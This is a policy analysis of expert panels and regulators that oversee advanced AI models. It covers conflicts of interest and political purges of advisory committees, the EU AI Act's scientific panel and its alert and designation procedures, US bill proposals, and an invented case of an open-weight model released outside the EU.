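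Campaigners may be biased even if they have no financial interest. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a US National Academies review of FDA committees, uses the term "intellectual bias" for strong convictions that might prevent members from weighing evidence fairly. This bias is harder to regulate than financial interests because experts who have studied a danger for years usually have an opinion about it. An AI panel that excluded everyone who had publicly expressed or dismissed worry about AI would lose many of its most knowledgeable candidates.

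It can also be hard to tell whose interests a campaigner or donor serves. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a hearing at which many members of the public urged the FDA to approve a drug. Many of these speakers had received money from the drug's maker, for travel for example, or represented groups in a coalition campaigning for the drug.

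Some donors fund both AI safety research and AI companies. METR's funding includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the United Nations' AI panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed. Such a donor might want harsher scrutiny of AI in general but gentler treatment of one company, so even if a panel discloses the tie, readers won't know which way to correct for it.

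### Two purges of American advisers

Officials can change a panel's advice by replacing its members instead of persuading them. In July 2014, NIH sent emails dismissing 11 members of NSABB, the board that had reviewed the bird flu papers. All 11 had served since the board began in 2005. NIH said this was routine turnover because their terms had run out and it wanted fresh expertise. Three months later, the government paused gain-of-function funding and asked the reshaped board to advise on what should replace the pause.

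The official explanation is plausible, because the government had repeatedly extended the members' terms and nine years is a long time to serve. But NIH funded the research the board reviewed, and the board hadn't met for well over a year. Nobody could easily tell a routine rotation from the removal of awkward critics, because the members had stayed on at NIH's discretion instead of leaving on a known date.

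The second case is much clearer. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and only replacing every member would restore public confidence. His department noted that without the removals, the Trump administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028.

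Conflicts of interest had been a serious problem on the committee, but mostly in earlier years. Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting one fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy named eight replacements within two days. At least two had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, which is also a conflict of interest, though in the opposite direction.

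That August, the government fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she commit in advance to approving the new committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied this. In December the committee voted to end the advice that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and the CDC adopted the change. In March 2026, a federal judge suspended the appointments of 13 of the new members and the committee's votes, finding that the government had probably broken the law on how advisory committees are formed.

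The court's ruling shows that legal rules on membership can work, but it came nine months after the removals. An AI panel unable to work for nine months could miss several generations of models. The case also shows that officials can use a complaint about one kind of capture to bring about another, and that published declarations help outsiders check whether the complaint is true.

### What the EU panel's rules prevent

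Article 68 of the AI Act bars panel members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. The European Commission's regulation on the panel also bars them from having any employment or contract with an AI provider "which could affect" their independence.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) is stricter and bars any contract with a provider. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation's wording is more workable, but the secretariat has to decide which contracts could affect a member's independence. The AI Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, so it can influence who takes part in an alert addressed to it.

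The bar applies only when an expert applies and during the term, so an expert could leave an AI company the day before applying and return the day after the term ended. Members must declare their jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, along with large shareholdings, patents, public positions on AI and the interests of close relatives. They must also report upcoming activities, which would cover a job offer they had accepted but not one they were hoping for.

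The rules do less about the Commission's own influence:

- **Appointment.** The Commission chooses all 60 members for two-year terms and can renew them without limit. It doesn't have to explain why it hasn't renewed someone.
- **Dismissal.** The regulation lets the Commission dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call adds members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively", which could describe almost anyone who annoys the secretariat.
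- **Replacement.** The Commission fills vacancies from a reserve list that it drew up itself.
- **Pay.** Members receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If they start an alert themselves, they work on it unpaid.
- **Agenda.** At the November meeting, the AI Office presented the priorities that needed the panel's input. It also invited members to propose topics, "for discussion with the AI Office", as the European Commission put it.

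There is no public evidence that the Commission has used any of these powers to silence a member, and it has appointed several prominent critics of the industry. The rules matter more if a future Commission wants to avoid a trade dispute or attract an AI company's investment. Changing the panel by not renewing a few members would draw much less attention than Kennedy's method, and the first chance to do so comes in mid-2028.

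Not paying members for alerts is a smaller problem, but it already exists. A professor with a secure salary may be able to spend two weeks drafting an alert, while a self-employed expert probably can't. The rule also favors members whose employers, or their employers' donors, want them to spend time on a particular danger.

National quotas offer some protection because they stop any one government from filling the panel with its own people. No country can have more than three members, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or European Free Trade Association countries. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, complains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that member states pressed for these quotas at the expense of expertise. He has a point, since the smallest countries may have few specialists in advanced AI.

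### Members who test models for developers

Some members belong to organisations that work with the companies the panel oversees. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and both organisations have tested models for leading developers. FAR.AI also leads work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the AI Act, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), so it has ties to both the regulator and the developers.

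The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest with their biographies, and its appointment of these two shows that an employer's work for a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The regulation's wording allows this because it refers to the expert's own contracts with providers, not those of the expert's organisation. That distinction means little for someone who runs the organisation and needs its contracts to pay the staff.

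The guidance for applicants says that declaring an interest doesn't necessarily mean having a conflict. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can refuse to appoint the expert, exclude the member from certain meetings and drafting work, or require the member to abstain from particular votes. The documents that the secretariat must publish don't include these restrictions, so outsiders can see what a member has declared but may not be able to tell whether the member could still vote on an alert about a client.

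The AI Office could settle this by publishing the restrictions. It is also drafting criteria for outside evaluators' financial and management independence, and could use them to help decide when a panel member's employer is too close to a company.

### Excluding experts with ties

ICCL wanted the Commission to exclude every candidate with a conflict of interest. Its letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who said that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL argued that AI companies had invested for years in universities and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, and that Europe had enough publicly funded academics to fill the panel.

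Zenner argues that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through research grants, paid testing or policy work. He thinks this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He particularly wants people who have tested advanced models themselves, many of whom needed a developer's permission to do so.

Danielle Li's study of NIH grant reviews found that reviewers favoured applications related to their own work, but were also better at telling which of those applications were good. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. These reviewers had intellectual ties to the applicants but no financial stake, so the result is stronger support for keeping experts with strong opinions on a panel than for keeping a company's consultants.

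*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reported in 2006 that the FDA could let an expert with a conflict of interest take part if the conflict was unlikely to affect the integrity of the expert's work and the need for the expert outweighed the conflict. Officials judge both conditions, and they may be lenient when they find it hard to recruit experts.

A panel of 60 can be stricter than that without losing much knowledge. Members who have tested a developer's models could explain the evidence and answer questions, but not draft or vote on an alert about that developer or its direct competitors. The Commission would then have to leave recused members out of the total when working out a majority. Banning testers from the panel would lose their expertise on every model, although they have a conflict over only a few.

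### Remedies and the evidence for them

Separate funding has the best evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors re-measured a sample of their results. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, separate funding may not explain all of the improvement.

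A modest fund would pay for alerts that EU panel members start themselves. If each of the 60 members could claim five days a year at a hypothetical rate of €500 a day, the fund would cost at most €150,000 a year. The Joint Research Centre could administer it, so that members wouldn't have to ask the AI Office for money to criticise its inaction.

There is also decent evidence for non-renewable terms. The European Court of Human Rights replaced six-year renewable terms with single nine-year terms in 2010, and Øyvind Stiansen found that judges then became less favourable to the governments that had nominated them. Nine years is too long for AI, where expertise dates quickly, but a single four-year term would remove the temptation to please the Commission and regularly bring in new members.

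Rules against arbitrary dismissal help only if someone enforces them in time. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse in a government department. In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general without doing this. A judge ruled in September that the removals were unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Members of the EU panel might do better in the EU's courts, but a case could easily outlast a two-year term.

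Publishing dissents has mixed effects. After the US Federal Reserve began to release full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members came better prepared but became more inclined to conform. Panel members might similarly hesitate to oppose famous colleagues in public. The panel could reduce this hesitation by publishing the vote count and the minority's reasons, without names, once the AI Office has closed the case. If 25 members had supported a failed alert, the public would learn that a large minority was worried.

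Letting several bodies raise an alert is the remedy that depends least on the integrity of any one panel. In pathogen research, one agency's mistake was enough to keep a project from review. Suppose pressure would silence each of three bodies 30% of the time. If the pressures were independent, all three would stay silent only 2.7% of the time. If the same ministry appointed all three, the figure could be close to 30%. A panel, a foreign safety institute and a protected group of company scientists would therefore be a better combination than three committees in Brussels.

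More routes also give rivals and campaigners more bodies to influence, and they need to win over only one. This risk is acceptable for a procedure that only starts an examination, provided that each body discloses who supplied its evidence and the authority checks that evidence before taking any action on the model.

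## What should follow an alert?

After an alert, the authority should at least have to reply with reasons, and there is a good case for requiring it to investigate too. The decision to restrict a model is better left to the authority, because it involves more than science. The EU's rules require a decision within two weeks but don't guarantee reasons or an investigation.

### Four possible duties

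| Duty | What the authority must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with reasons | Explain why it will or won't act | It can refuse politely every time |
| Investigate | Examine the model before closing the alert | Weak alerts take up staff time |
| Temporary limit | Delay or restrict the model for a fixed period while it investigates | A false alarm costs the provider sales, and the limit does little once people have downloaded the model |
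| Binding stop | Take the model off the market because the experts say so | Unelected experts make a decision that also affects trade, jobs and security |

Even a duty only to reply can have some effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer each one addressed to the department within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Its reputation and detailed public reports may explain this rate better than the deadline does.

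A duty to reply doesn't make anyone act quickly, though. After a train collision in 1969, the board called for systems that automatically stop trains. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

Giving reasons would take the EU's AI Office little extra work, because it must evaluate each alert anyway. It could send its reasons to the panel immediately and publish them when they would no longer help attackers.

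A duty to investigate would take more staff time. An authority that received dozens of weak alerts might have to neglect better leads. So many weak alerts are unlikely in the EU, where an alert already needs 31 votes. The first step of an investigation could also be small, such as a few days of testing.

Temporary limits make the most sense just before a release that nobody can undo. They should expire automatically unless the authority renews them on new evidence, so that a provider doesn't lose months of sales to an unresolved suspicion. The American vaccine pause of 2021 lasted ten days, long enough to find more cases.

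A binding stop would be the quickest remedy, but it would make the panel a much more attractive target for capture. It would also be legally doubtful in the EU, whose courts have since 1958 limited the discretionary powers that EU institutions can delegate to other bodies.

### From alert to designation

An alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't require it to. *Recital 113* (Mishcon de Reya) treats alerts as a supplement to the AI Office's own monitoring for models that might need designation.

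If the AI Office decides to act, it can ask the provider for documents and evaluate the model. It must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission can demand access to the model's weights and everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run.

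The Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk under Articles 51 and 52. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* mentions the criteria on size and types of data, while a European Commission document emphasises capability tests, users, scalability and access to tools.

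| Annex XIII criterion | Likely effect for a small but dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, training data and training compute | Counts against designation |
| Types of input and output, including biological sequences | Could help with a biology model |
| Test results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Usually the best argument for designation |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Helps with a popular online service |
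| Number of registered end users | Helps with a popular online service |

The last two criteria work poorly for open-weight models. People who download a model don't have to register with its developer, so a model could be running in thousands of companies with no registered users. The Commission could use download counts instead, but one company may download a model many times, or download it once and run it on a thousand computers.

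No European Commission page names a model below 10^25 FLOP that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate such models but gives no example. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) doesn't mention a designation, and neither does the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting. A designation should eventually become public, because the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

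The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, so the lack of public cases is mild evidence that it has been reluctant to do so or hasn't found a suitable model. But the AI Office has had its full investigative powers for only four months.

### How a provider can contest the decision

A recital reproduced by Springlex gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before deciding. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

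A provider can request reassessment starting six months after designation, but only for new reasons. If it believes the Commission misread the original evidence, it must instead go to the EU's General Court, usually within about two months. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A provider has further rights if the Commission wants to fine it. The July regulation gives it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can see the documents behind those findings, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full versions. It cannot see the panel's confidential papers or internal correspondence unless the Commission needs them to prove an infringement. Panel members can therefore criticise a draft alert frankly in internal emails.

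### Measures up to withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are worded as requests, but a provider that refuses one risks the same fine as a provider that withholds documents.

The AI Act Service Desk edition of Article 93 doesn't limit withdrawal to models the Commission has designated. The Commission could therefore try to withdraw a dangerous small model without designating it first. This would save time, but the provider would probably argue that withdrawal was disproportionate for a model with no systemic-risk duties.

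The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue could produce a fix sooner than a contested decision would, but the Act sets no time limit for the dialogue.

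The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. But the Commission must first find, at least on initial evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

That condition makes the emergency power least useful for the models that alerts are meant to catch. A provider below the compute threshold has no duty to assess or reduce systemic risks, so it may release a dangerous model without breaking the Act. The Commission might find a minor breach, such as a missing summary of the training data, but a court could reasonably doubt that this breach justified keeping the model off the market.

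A provider could also challenge the emergency power itself. The two articles of the Act that the regulation cites as its legal basis cover evaluations and the procedure for fines, not emergency restrictions.

### American proposals in December 2026

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which is law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

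Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws, and the company has promised to rewrite that wording.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Role of experts |
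|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations inform the regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released | Evaluations would inform approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Could limit how fast capabilities grow; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |
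| Anthropic's draft | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model | Evaluators need no licence |

Nothing public about these proposals suggests that outside scientists could make the regulator open a case. The experts would mainly evaluate models that the law already covered. A virologist worried about a model the law didn't cover could write to the regulator, as any member of the public could.

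The MONITOR Act would reduce the need for alerts about the models it covered, because the regulator would have to approve them before release. But someone has to define an "advanced" model, and efficient or specialised models could fall outside the definition. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could spot a danger early, but only at companies that had them. Most of that draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

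Anthropic's draft gives companies the strongest protection against a mistaken ban, because an independent judge would hear the evidence first. But scientists who had found that a model could help plan an attack probably couldn't show that one was "imminent", as the draft requires, because they wouldn't know who might use the model or when. Prosecutors probably could if they had intercepted a plan. If the government had to wait for signs of an attack, it would often be too late to restrict an open-weight model.

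The American proposals would give a regulator clearer power to stop a model than the AI Act does, but only the EU has a formal way for outside scientists to warn about a model the rules have missed.

### MetLife and the need for reasons

American financial law has used both a fixed threshold and expert judgement. After the 2008 crisis, Congress placed banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators who could designate other financial companies for similar treatment if their collapse might threaten the economy.

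MetLife, a very large insurer, was once covered automatically because it owned a bank. It gave up its status as a banking group in 2013. The council told MetLife that July that it was under consideration and designated it in December 2014, by nine votes to one. The member appointed for his insurance expertise voted against.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down the designation for three main reasons:

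- **Likelihood.** The council's published guidance said that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- **Size of the harm.** The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy. The council described how losses could spread from MetLife, but didn't estimate what other firms would actually lose.
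- **Cost.** The council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that it couldn't judge whether designation was appropriate while ignoring its costs.

The council had written more than 300 pages about MetLife, so a long record isn't necessarily adequate. The Treasury argued that the judge had second-guessed the regulators and overlooked lessons from the crisis. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, after a change of administration. By the end of that year, the council had also released the three other companies it had designated under this power.

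The ruling was fairly narrow. The council could have changed its approach to likelihood if it had acknowledged the change and explained why. Collyer didn't say that MetLife was safe or that regulators had to wait for a crisis.

An AI regulator could make the same mistakes. It might describe a terrible attack without estimating how likely the model was to enable one, or ignore its own published criteria because a case felt urgent. To defend a designation, it would need:

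- published criteria, and an explanation of any departure from them;
- an account of how the model's ability could lead to harm, with a rough estimate of the likelihood and size of that harm;
- the exact version of the model tested, the tools and settings used, and the failed attempts as well as the successful ones;
- the provider's objections and any dissent within the panel, with an answer to each serious point;
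- an estimate of the costs to the provider and users, and a reason why a milder step wouldn't be enough.

EU courts wouldn't apply American rules about costs, but EU law requires authorities to give reasons and act proportionately, so much the same record would help in those courts.

The council took about 17 months to designate MetLife after telling the company it was under consideration. At that pace, an AI regulator would often finish its work on a model after better ones had replaced it. A short record should be enough to justify a document request or a brief delay, and the regulator could build a fuller record while it investigated.

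### An invented case: the model that anyone can download

In this invented case, a small company outside the EU publishes the weights of a language model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% of the EU threshold. The European Commission normally treats a language model above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so the panel can send an alert about this one. The company doesn't have to notify the Commission. Because its licence is free and open-source, it also doesn't have to keep technical documents for the AI Office or appoint a representative in the EU.

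Ten days later, a university researcher finds that the model can break into realistic copies of hospital networks. She doesn't work with the company, so the AI Office's whistleblower tool isn't meant for her. The complaint tool covers alleged infringements by providers of AI systems, and she isn't alleging one. She emails a member of the scientific panel instead.

| Day | What happens | What sets the timing |
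|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company publishes the weights | The company |
| 10 | The researcher finds the danger | Assumed |
| 13 | A panel member agrees to look at it | Assumed |
| 20 | Panel members repeat her result on a downloaded copy | Assumed |
| 34 | At least 31 members back an alert, and the panel sends it | Assumed |
| 46 | The AI Office asks for another test | Allowed at any time before it decides |
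| 53 | The panel answers, and the two weeks start again | Assumed |
| 67 | The AI Office decides to act and informs the AI Board | Legal deadline |
| 70 | The Commission asks the company for documents | Assumed |
| 91 | The company answers, with few records to send | Deadline chosen by the Commission |
| 125 | The AI Office finishes its evaluation | No legal deadline |
| 139 | The company finishes responding to the planned decision | At least ten working days |
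| 153 | The Commission designates the model and requests its withdrawal | No legal deadline |

The process takes 153 days, 86 of them after the AI Office has decided to act. The evaluation takes the longest, followed by the wait for documents, and neither has a fixed legal limit. The AI Office's extra question adds 19 days to the two weeks it would otherwise have had.

Much of this delay is avoidable. The AI Office can download the model, so it needn't wait for the company's documents before testing it. If it decided within two days of receiving the alert, tested the model for a week and treated the case as urgent, the Commission could request withdrawal on about day 45. The Commission would have to argue that it could withdraw the model without designating it first. The emergency power wouldn't help, because this company has met the few duties that apply to it.

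But even the fast version would be too late to contain the model. If 50,000 people had downloaded it by day 10, withdrawing it on the day of the discovery would have left those copies in circulation. The company would stop offering downloads, but people could still share the copies they had, and a recall can't make anonymous users delete theirs.

Someone could also remove the model's safeguards and publish the altered version. Under the Commission's guidelines, that person normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so the Commission would have little power over that person under the rules for general-purpose models.

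Designation would still be useful if the company planned a stronger model, since the Commission would learn from the investigation what to look for and the company would have to assess the designated model's risks. Hospitals would need a warning more urgently than a designation. The AI Office could ask national cyber agencies to warn them on day 34, as soon as it received the alert, without waiting for designation.
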